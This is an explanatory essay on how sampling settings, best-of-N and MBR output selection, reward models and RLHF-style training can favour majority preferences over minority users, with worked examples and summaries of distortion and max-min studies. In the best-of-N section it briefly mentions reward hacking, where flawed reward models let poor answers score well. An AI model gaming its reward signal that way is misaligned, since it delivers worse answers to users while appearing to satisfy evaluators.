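# How tuning language model decoding and output selection to human preferences affects different groups of users

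## How model outputs are sampled and selected, and where human judgements enter

A large language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is, and decoding turns these probabilities into words. Many systems also use output selection, which means they generate several candidate answers to the same question and show the user only one. Developers tend to adjust both steps to suit people's preferences, using either raters' judgements or a second model that predicts them. But people want different things from an answer, and the raters may not resemble the users. A setting that pleases the typical rater can therefore work better for some languages, dialects, styles or populations than for others, even if the model itself is unchanged.

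### Sampling

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a number, the logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such next-token probabilities:

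P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The decoding procedure picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the model assigns probability 0.6 to a short answer ("eight minutes") and 0.4 to a detailed one with timings for different sizes and textures. Real answers are many tokens long, but the first few often determine which kind of answer follows, so treating each answer as a single token is a reasonable simplification. The 0.6 is the model's probability of giving a short answer, which need not match the share of users who would like one.

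The most familiar setting is temperature, T, which divides the logits before the softmax. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability becomes

pᵢ(T) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most likely token, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step.

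Two other common methods exclude some tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the short answer has a probability of 0.6 and the detailed answer 0.4, setting p to 0.6 removes the detailed answer, while setting it to 0.61 keeps the detailed answer at 0.4.

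| Setting | Short answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (model's own probabilities) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Greedy decoding, or top-k with k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-p at 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-p at 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p at 0.65 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows differ because the lower temperature has already raised the short answer's probability above the threshold. Settings that each look mild can together remove an answer, and the order in which the software applies them affects the result.

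Excluding unlikely tokens can make sampled text more coherent. Holtzman and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, and found that searching for the most probable text produced repetitive loops, while sampling from the unaltered probabilities produced incoherence. They attributed the incoherence to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, each with a negligible probability but together drawn fairly often. A fixed k works poorly because a sentence sometimes has hundreds of reasonable continuations and sometimes only one. Top-p adjusts the number of tokens it keeps to the shape of the distribution. Min-p, a later method, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, it keeps both answers about the egg. None of these rules distinguishes unlikely tokens that are nonsense from unlikely tokens that some readers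 would have preferred.

### Selecting one of several candidates

In *When Life Gives You Samples*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) divide multi-sample systems into two steps, generating a pool of outputs and choosing from it. They choose five samples per question, which they consider a realistic load for a large production system.

In best-of-N selection, the system samples N answers, scores each with a reward model and shows the one with the highest score. A reward model is a model that developers train on human comparisons of answers so that it can give any answer a number. As Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out, only the order of the scores matters here: doubling every score changes nothing. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give the resulting probability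 of an answer y as

P(y shown) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

where F(y) is the probability that a random sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If the reward model places the detailed answer above the short one, best-of-5 shows it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If the order is reversed, the figure falls to 0.4⁵, or 1%, and users who wanted detail almost never get it. The model's own 0.4 hardly matters any more.

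A larger pool gives the reward model's score more influence over which answer is selected. When there are many candidates, some that aren't good answers will still score well because of faults in the reward model, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nonetheless optimal for win rate, a common measure of how often the selected answer beats a reference answer, counting ties as half. Their proof assumes a single true ranking of answers, which may not hold when groups of users want different things.

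Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection needs no reward model. It chooses the candidate that agrees best, on average, with the other candidates under some measure of agreement u:

chosen answer = the candidate h with the highest average of u(h, yⱼ) over the samples yⱼ

*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes MBR selection as picking the candidate at the centre of the samples. Suppose u is 1 when two answers are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Five samples about the egg will then yield a short answer whenever at least three are short, which happens 68% of the time. With 25 samples, the figure is 85%. With this simple measure, MBR selection makes the model's most common kind of answer even more common.

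The amount of human judgement in the method depends on the choice of measure. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) lists BLEURT, COMET and BERTScore as usual choices. BLEURT and COMET were trained on people's quality ratings, whereas BERTScore compares texts using a language model's internal representations. Translation systems can also rank candidates with a quality estimation metric, a model trained to match human ratings that scores a translation without a reference translation.

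A third kind of scorer is the LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade answers in place of a human rater. A judge can grade candidates one at a time, as a reward model does, or pick from the whole pool in one pass, as Khairi and colleagues propose. It can also measure agreement between candidates for MBR. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, tested MBR with an LLM judge on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two benchmarks of general instruction-following. This method beat greedy decoding, best-of-N with a judge that saw each answer alone, and MBR with simpler measures of word overlap or similarity. The gains held for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

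### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Raters find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a mark out of ten. Developers therefore collect pairs, one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", and fit scores to them with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a test suite for reward models, state it in its usual form. For a question x and answers y₁ and y₂ with scores r, the probability that a rater chooses y₁ is

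P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score makes no difference.

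The Bradley-Terry formula includes the question and the answers but has no term for the rater. It pools preferences, treating comparisons from many raters as if one person had made them. When two raters disagree about the same pair of answers, the model can represent this only as a smaller gap between the answers' scores, the same gap it would show if every rater were unsure. Sriraman and Block say that most empirical work assumes the Bradley-Terry model for practical purposes. They doubt that a true numerical reward exists in any meaningful sense when only comparisons are observed.

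### Where developers use human ratings

Human judgement enters reward models and translation metrics through their training data. It enters sampling settings more informally, when researchers compare samplers and recommend one. Holtzman and colleagues supported top-p with a measure that combined human ratings and statistics. *Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 60 settings on seven models, using 2.2 million generated continuations of news, encyclopedia and fiction passages. Automatic metrics covered the whole set, while five native English speakers ranked 39 competing continuations of one prompt from each of the three sources. One of the automatic metrics also depended on human writing, because it measured closeness to English text that people had written.

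A small panel of human raters provided some of the evidence for min-p, a sampling method that widely used software such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM now offers. For *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) recruited raters through the survey platform Prolific, requiring them to be fluent in English and to use language models several times a week. After attention checks, 54 remained. They rated stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity from 1 to 10. At temperature 1 and the more diverse settings, average quality was 8.02 for min-p, 7.67 for top-p and 7.96 for plain sampling. An LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also compared creative writing by another model against a fixed baseline, and min-p's best win rate was 56.5%, against 53.2% for temperature alone. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p was better on both quality and diversity.

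Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the same ratings and disagreed with the original analysis, which had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. Min-p scored significantly higher in five of twelve comparisons at the more diverse settings, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. In written comments, more raters favoured plain sampling than min-p. Nguyen and colleagues ran a second study and interpreted it as support for min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p led in that study mainly at settings where every sampler scored below its own best.

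Schaeffer and colleagues seem right to reject at least the claim that min-p wins consistently. If ratings from 54 people cannot reliably separate three samplers on average, they also cannot show whether some subgroup of those people would have chosen differently. The recruitment filter also excluded people who seldom use these systems or are not fluent in English.

### Temperature learned from preferences

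Some systems no longer leave the temperature to a developer. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, added a small network to Llama 3.0-8B-Instruct that reads the model's internal state and chooses among six temperatures from 0 to 1. They froze the rest of the model. Training works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the system samples temperatures from the small network and generates several answers with them.
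2. A reward model scores the answers. For mathematics, a check against the known solution replaces it.
3. The temperature behind the highest-scoring answer becomes "chosen" and the one behind the lowest "rejected".
4. A loss of the Bradley-Terry type, −log σ(β log P(chosen T) − β log P(rejected T)), raises the probability of the chosen temperature. Here σ is the logistic function and β a constant.

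After training on 4,000 examples, the network assigned low temperatures to school mathematics, high ones to stories and mostly intermediate ones to general requests. It assigned 0 to a question about the capital of Guinea-Bissau and 1 to a request for a story about a bitter rivalry. Another version sets the temperature token by token. When asked for stories in which every sentence begins with "Ab", it used an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the others.

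On general requests, the learned temperature won between 51% and 55% of comparisons with each fixed temperature. These margins are small, and the same reward model, ArmoRM, was used both to pick the training pairs and to judge the results. The figures therefore show that the method moves answers towards what ArmoRM scores highly, but they don't measure whether people would prefer those answers, or which people would. In the egg example, a reward model that scored short answers higher would push the learned temperature towards 0, where the detailed answer no longer appears.

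Later work has mostly turned from preferences to answers that a program can check. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, trained a network to predict both temperature and top-p for each token, using the models' own sampled solutions to mathematics problems. On four sets of competition problems, it raised one model's average accuracy from 42.6% to 46.1%. Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, reward their network for correct mathematics and code, without reward models or preference labels. The token-level version improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10.2% over the best fixed setting at the same token budget. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) applies the idea during training, with a temperature policy and the language model learning together from the same task reward. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026), also about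 training, reports that the temperatures under which successful attempts were most likely generally differed from the fixed temperature in use.

For questions that have a correct answer, correctness is a fairer target than popularity, but it doesn't determine whether an answer about eggs should be long or short. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that users could ask for a sampling style in ordinary words. When a prompt asked for low diversity, their network lowered its average temperature by 0.11 and its top-p by 0.06 without any training to do so. Further training made such responses more than 95% consistent.

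### Selection at answer time and preference training

Sampling settings and output selection act when the system answers, without changing the language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A developer who stops using a reward model to pick answers therefore gets the old behaviour back. Preference training, by contrast, changes the weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Other methods train directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

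The same reward models serve both training and output selection, so a fault in one can reach users by either route. Output selection can also feed into training. Pukdee and colleagues note that developers commonly build preference data by best-of-N, in which they sample several answers, label the best one "chosen", and train on the result. When a reward model does the labelling, training carries its ranking into the next model's weights.

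How far a finding about a reward model carries over depends on whether the reward model is used to select outputs or to train the language model. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 candidates on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The correlation was much weaker in PPO training with 17 reward models. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, and some of the highest scorers did badly because their developers had built them on a different base model from the one in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one.

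Most of those tasks have right answers, and personal taste is harder. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences and compares how the models rank on the test with how they rank in use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Both are weak, though higher than the correlations for two rival benchmarks, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. The benchmark did much better on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, so it may be of some use for finding the best reward models but little use for ordering the rest.

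A disparity in a reward model's scores is therefore a reason to expect one in the answers that best-of-N selects, and a weaker reason to expect one after training, but it guarantees neither. Best-of-N can only select from the candidates that were sampled. If top-p at 0.6 has already removed every detailed answer about the egg, a bias against detailed answers cannot affect the selection. Studies that score fixed pairs of texts measure something different from studies that examine the answers users finally see.

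### Subject, writer and reader

The people affected by these choices can relate to a text in different ways. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) distinguishes between the genders of the person speaking, the person addressed and the person the text is about. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study, distinguishes fairness towards the user from fairness towards third parties, such as job candidates whom a system evaluates. It argues that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

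For decoding and output selection, a group can be affected in three ways:

- **As the subject of the text.** A change of temperature might alter how often a story about a Muslim or a woman turns hostile, whoever asked for the story.
- **As writers of the input.** The system has to understand a question in Japanese, or in African American Language (AAL), the variety of English also called African American English, and any reward model has to score the answer in the light of that question.
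- **As readers with their own wishes.** Two people can type the same words about an egg and want different answers.

One person can be in all three positions at once, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A filter that removes hostile sentences about a group does not help a member of that group whose dialect the reward model handles poorly. The second and third positions are easy to confuse because the person who writes a question usually also reads the answer, but their problems differ in kind. If a reward model gives a good answer a lower score because the question was in dialect, that is an error that better data could correct. When readers disagree about length, each may be right about what suits them, so a single score for each answer cannot satisfy them all, however accurate it is.

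## One score for users who disagree: a worked example and its theory

Suppose 80% of the people who ask how long to boil an egg want the short answer and 20% want the detailed one. A developer collects comparisons from raters with the same mix of tastes and fits one reward model to the pooled results. Since 80% of raters choose the short answer, the Bradley-Terry model scores it ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 points higher than the detailed one. The language model hasn't changed and still gives a short answer with probability 0.6 and a detailed one with probability 0.4.

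### Selecting with the pooled score

If the system shows a single sample, people who want a short answer get one 60% of the time, and people who want detail get it 40% of the time. Average satisfaction is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%.

With best-of-4, users get a detailed answer only if all four samples are detailed, because any short answer scores higher. The chance that all four are detailed is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. Average satisfaction rises to 78%, but the minority's falls from 40% to 2.6%.

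A developer who checked the new system by its overall win rate would probably be pleased, since best-of-4 would score 61% against a single sample. That figure would not show that its win rate among the minority would be 31%.

Because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, the size of the majority doesn't affect which answer the system shows. The short answer leads by 0.04 points at a 51/49 split and by 4.6 points at 99/1, but best-of-4 shows it 97.4% of the time in both cases. This looks worthwhile at 99/1, where average satisfaction rises from 60% to 96%. At 51/49, the average rises only from 50.2% to 50.9%, and nearly half of all users lose almost all chance of seeing the answer they wanted.

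With a split that close, which side loses can depend on which raters are sampled. If the developer drew 101 raters at random from the 51/49 population and asked each once, the panel would have about a 42% chance of favouring the detailed answer. If it did, best-of-4 would show that answer 87% of the time.

### Training with a penalty

Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The developer maximises the expected score minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the well-known solution:

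new probability of y = original probability of y × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here r(y) is the score and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With a penalty weight λ of 1, a score lead of ln 4 multiplies the odds of a short answer by four, from 0.6 : 0.4 to 2.4 : 0.4, so the detailed answer has a probability of 14%.

With this formula, unlike with best-of-N, the result depends on the size of the lead. At the same penalty weight, the detailed answer would keep a 39% share after a 51/49 vote and 0.7% after a 99/1 vote. Training can still reduce the detailed answer's share more than best-of-N does. Halving the penalty weight cuts it from 14% to 4%, whereas best-of-2 would leave it at 16%.

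The minority's loss under best-of-4 comes from the score used for selection, not from a lack of suitable candidates. The same four samples include at least one detailed answer with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, so selecting by the minority's own score would satisfy it 87% of the time. This requires information, or a guess, about which kind of user is asking.

| Procedure | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Average |
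|---|---|---|---|
| One sample from the original model | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Best-of-4 with the pooled score | 97.4% | 2.6% | 78% |
| Training on the pooled score, penalty weight 1, one sample | 86% | 14% | 71% |
| Best-of-4 with each group's own score | 97.4% | 87% | 95% |

These numbers assume that there are only two kinds of answer, and that each user is fully satisfied by one and gets nothing from the other. They also assume that raters have the same mix of tastes as users and always choose what they would want for themselves, that the developer has enough comparisons to learn the 80/20 split exactly, and that the four samples are independent. The loss would be smaller if preferences were less absolute. For example, if a short answer were half as good as a detailed one for the minority, best-of-4 would reduce the minority's satisfaction from 70% to 51%.

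The example also assumes that everyone cares equally. A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, and one comparison says little about how strongly.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average satisfaction a method can lose because it sees only comparisons. In their model each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A user chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function and β sets how closely choices follow utilities. So each user follows a Bradley-Terry model, but different users have different utilities. The distortion of a method is the worst case, over all possible populations, of

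(highest achievable average utility) / (average utility under the method)

in the limit of unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that for some population the method delivers half of what was achievable.

The egg question shows how such a loss can arise. Suppose β is 4.6 and 18% of users have utility 1 for the detailed answer and 0 for the short one. The other 82% are almost indifferent, with utility 0.1 for the short answer and 0 for the detailed one. The users who need detail choose the detailed answer 99% of the time. The others choose the short answer only 61% of the time, but there are so many of them that the short answer wins 50.4% of all comparisons. The reward model therefore ranks the short answer first, and best-of-N with a large N almost always shows it. Its average utility is 0.082, less than half the 0.18 that the detailed answer would have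 given.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens as the difference in utility grows. In this example one group cares ten times as much as the other, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many users take part. Their proof uses a population like the one above with many possible answers, balanced so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The data then contain no trace of which answer a minority badly needs.

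They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which has no reward model and looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. They also cover direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In their analysis, DPO is equivalent to RLHF.

| Method | No limit on departure from the original model | With a limit |
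|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D(β) | at least D(β) |
| NLHF | D(β) | D(β) |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β for large β, at most D(β)² | can grow exponentially with β, or without bound for some ways of pairing answers |

Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user would pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. That gives a β of about 4.6 and a D(β) of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable as a worst case. The upper bound for RLHF without a limit is then about 5.5.

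They do not analyse best-of-N, but as N grows it settles on the highest-scoring answer the model can produce, just as RLHF does when nothing holds it near the original model. The middle column for RLHF therefore also describes best-of-N with a very large N, but it has no figure for four or five samples.

The exponential result for RLHF depends on an unusual arrangement of data, which involves three answers, a, b and c. Most people like c best, like a slightly and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Nearly all comparisons involving a or b pair them with c. Because of the minority's strong preference, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a. If the original model almost never produces c, and the limit prevents training from changing that, training can only shift probability between a and b. It then moves nearly all of that probability to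 b, even though most people prefer a.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the original model tends to give. For RLHF with clipped rewards, they find that distortion in a representative case grows roughly as β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities. Without a mismatch, this form of RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users differ. This seems a fair correction for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers, but it is less reassuring for those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers.

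Neither result protects a minority. In the original 80/20 example, always showing the short answer gives an average utility of 0.8, the most any single policy can achieve, so its distortion is 1 even though a fifth of users get nothing. Gölz and colleagues leave open how to extend their model to fairness, and say that a high average is necessary but not sufficient.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculate distortion separately for each group, comparing what the group receives with the best fixed mix of answers for that group. They tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, used the comparisons to learn which coffees to serve, and measured the benefit with held-out ratings. Compared with serving the four coffees equally often, methods that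 learned one mix for everybody raised average welfare but lowered it for several subgroups. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) and 1.12 under equal serving. A policy that could serve groups differently reached 1.08.

The losses are modest, but they come from real ratings. Brodkey and colleagues defined the groups by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise, and chose them partly by looking for groups with unusual tastes in a reserved sample. The study therefore shows that pooled learning can raise the average while harming subgroups, but not how often this happens.

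### When one reward can represent a population

A single set of Bradley-Terry scores often cannot reproduce the choices of a mixed population. Suppose the egg question also has a medium-length answer, and the 80% rank the answers short, medium, detailed while the 20% rank them in reverse. In pooled comparisons, short beats medium, medium beats detailed, and short beats detailed, each 80% of the time. Scores that fit the first two results put short ahead of detailed by 2 × ln 4, which predicts that short wins 94% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of different Bradley-Terry models is not a Bradley-Terry model.

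In this case the misfit is harmless for best-of-N, because the order is still the one that the majority's votes imply, but errors in the order matter more. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with at least two answers and two types of user, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which answer has the highest average reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had proved a special case in 2023. The population with a needy 18% shows why the comparisons are not enough. They favour the short answer 50.4% of the time, as would those of a population in which every user very slightly preferred it. The two populations therefore produce the same data even though their best answers differ.

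With unlimited data, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, the share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives in the dataset. Gölz and colleagues use the same fact about RLHF. One consequence is that answers nobody strongly wants can come out on top. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user who are rating summaries:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward |
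|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins slightly more than half of its comparisons, so its Borda count is the highest.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives raters saw. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions and the top choice for 136, even though people's preferences stayed the same.

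These proofs show what can go wrong, but a pooled reward model may still do well in ordinary cases. Shirali and colleagues relabelled chatbot conversations using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and mid-length texts. A reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on comparisons where all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person also helps, because it allows an approximate correction for disagreement.

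### MaxMin-RLHF and the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, provided an early theorem and test of what a single reward does to minorities. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between what it gains from the shared model and what it would gain from a model trained for it alone. Under assumptions that include rewards linear in a set of features, they prove that

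alignment gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. C depends on the features and the training penalty. More data of the same composition does not remove the gap, and it grows as the group gets smaller or more unusual.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward. But any single model, including the one they propose, must leave a gap when groups want incompatible things. The theorem is more useful for showing which groups lose most.

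Their experiments used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on different ratios of majority to minority raters and tested how often it predicted each group's choices. The last column below weights the two accuracies by the groups' shares of the training data.

| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted by group size |
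|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

A ratio of 2:1 was enough to push the minority's accuracy below the 50% that guessing would give, and most of the fall had happened by then. The weighted accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who tested the reward model on raters in the same proportions as the training data might not notice the fall.

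These are results for the scoring model alone. For the outputs, Chakraborty and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off group:

1. They assign each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices, refit the reward models, and repeat until the groups settle.
2. At each step of training, they find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model.
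3. They update the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for leaving the original model.

In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, the majority, 80% of the data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded text, while the max-min method produced text that was positive and short.

The larger test used Tulu2, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. For one pair of groups, the minority's win rate was 52% after ordinary RLHF on balanced data and 45% on 10:1 data. After max-min training, the minority's win rate was 60% and the majority's was 57.5%. The majority's had been 55.1% after ordinary RLHF on 10:1 data. Two other pairs of groups showed a similar pattern.

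Each of these win rates comes from 50 prompts and has a standard error of about seven points, so the consistency across the three pairs is more persuasive than any single gap. Chakraborty and colleagues also say they trained their group reward models on an even split of users, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary RLHF on balanced data. In that comparison, the minority gained 8 points on the first pair, 2 on the second and 3 on the third.

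The film-review test also had an easy solution because a review can be both positive and short, whereas an answer about an egg cannot be both short and detailed. If the developer drew one sample per question, applied no penalty and maximised the worst-off group's satisfaction, the system would show each kind of answer half the time. Each group would be satisfied 50% of the time, so average satisfaction would be lower than the untuned model's 56%. The result would be the same even if the minority were 1% of users.

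### Later work on max-min training

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. They confirmed that a single reward tends to favour the dominant group, but found that max-min training also serves small minorities poorly, approaching parity only when the minority share reached about 20%. Max-min training learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone, so a small group gets an inaccurate reward model, and training then maximises that inaccurate reward.

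Their alternative uses the whole dataset to learn features common to all groups, and uses each group's own data only to learn that group's weights on those features. In one variant, both groups liked short reviews, and the minority, which made up 1% of the data, also wanted positive ones. The minority's average score was 0.687 with the shared features and 0.590 with max-min training, compared with 0.808 when training on the true rewards. On school mathematics, the shared features helped when the minority was 10% of the data or less, but did worse than max-min at 15% and 20%. Pooling some of the data seems to help mainly when a group has too few comparisons of its own.

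*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) accepts that max-min training can protect minority views, but warns that sorting raters into many small groups leaves too little data in each, while sorting them into a few large groups hides differences within each group.

Some of the confirming evidence is weak. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 56% of the time and the other two groups' choices 40% and 41% of the time. They describe this as a majority dominating minorities, but each group had 20 raters, so group size cannot explain the gap. Overall accuracy was 46.9%, worse than guessing, which suggests that the reward model was poor more than that it was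 unfair.

Shirali and colleagues object to max-min on principle. Comparisons show only differences between scores, so adding ten points to both of the majority's scores for the egg answers would fit the data equally well. The minority would then count as worst off whatever the system showed, and max-min would always choose the detailed answer. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this dependence on arbitrary constants. The average is the natural choice if everyone counts equally. A developer can still use max-min by fixing a common scale for the groups' rewards, but choosing that scale means judging how much each group's dissatisfaction counts, which comparisons cannot determine. Shirali and colleagues say that how to combine rewards is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

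*APPA* (2026) notes that a plain average can hide poor service to some groups, while attending only to the worst-off group can stall learning once that group improves. Its intermediate method gives every group some weight, with more for those the model has served badly so far, and returns to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal.

### The case for averaging

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a classic argument for adding up people's utilities, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. The argument assumes that each user's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. It also assumes that society's preferences treat users symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every user is. The only rule that fits these conditions is to maximise the sum of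 utilities. This supports the goal of maximising average utility, even though a minority may sometimes lose. It doesn't support counting votes as a way to reach that goal, because votes don't record how much people care.

Votes and utilities come apart less when users agree. Shirali and colleagues approximate the probability that a random rater prefers one answer to another as

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V

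where m is the average difference in reward between the answers, V is how much that difference varies between users, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary reward models keep only the first term. If everyone sees the same difference, V is zero, the second term disappears and a single reward is exactly right. Brodkey and colleagues prove a counterpart for groups. When a group's members share a favourite answer, and the limit on departing from the original model allows the system to show it every time, their method's distortion for that group approaches 1 as data accumulate. Different groups may have different favourites.

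On many prompts, all groups agree about much of what makes an answer good. Suppose the original model gives a correct short answer 50% of the time, a correct detailed one 30% of the time and a wrong cooking time 20% of the time, and everyone ranks the wrong answer last. Best-of-4 with the pooled score cuts wrong answers from 20% to 0.2%, which helps every user, but it also cuts detailed answers from 30% to 6%. If the minority values a correct short answer half as much as a detailed one, its satisfaction falls slightly, from 55% to 53%. If the original model instead gave wrong answers 30% of the time and short ones 40%, the minority's satisfaction would rise from 50% to 56%. Whether a pooled score helps a minority therefore depends on both how many bad answers it removes and how far tastes differ. The quality of the reward model also matters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that how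 closely reward models match people's opinions depends more on the model than on the demographic group.

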